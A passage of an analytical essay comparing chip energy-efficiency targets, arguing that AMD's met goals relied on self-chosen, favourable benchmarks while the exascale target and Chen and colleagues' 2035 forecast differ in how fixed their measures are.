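| Intel zettascale | 64-bit arithmetic at similar power | 2022 to 2027 or 2028 | About 500x | 2.8–3.5x | Open, far out of reach |
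| San Francisco dinner | Inference per unit of data-centre capacity | 2026–2031 | 2500x | 4.8x | Open |

AMD chose the measure for the targets it met, and it already knew which products it would sell. Chips take years to design, so a five-year goal depends largely on projects already under way when the company announces it. The exascale target came from outside the industry, used a benchmark that nobody could adjust, and required technology that didn't yet exist. Intel chose its own target, but it had no finished design for most of the gain.

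AMD's scores also rely on favourable measures of speed. The node score used short tests of matrix multiplication, and the rack score combines measured arithmetic speed with data-sheet speeds for memory and links. Neither accounts for the low utilisation of real deployments. AMD's 2025 example assumed that racks reach 60% of their peak arithmetic speed, the level that Chen and colleagues set as a goal for 2035. A company can therefore meet its goal while its customers save much less energy per task.

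Company targets are also subject to a selection effect, because companies prefer to announce goals they expect to meet and have little reason to remind anyone of those they miss. When AMD announced its 30x goal in 2021, The Next Platform wrote that the company would not have brought it up if it had doubts, and guessed that it expected 35x to 40x. The final result was 37.85x. AMD's record is therefore evidence that the company knows its own product plans, but much weaker evidence about forecasts that depend on inventions by many organisations.

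The forecast by Chen and colleagues resembles the exascale target in its pace and its need for new technology, but it lacks a fixed benchmark. In 2035 a company could choose a task, a number format and a baseline that show a 1000x gain, even if typical users had gained far less. The exascale study fixed the speed and the power limit in advance, so Frontier's delay can be measured exactly.
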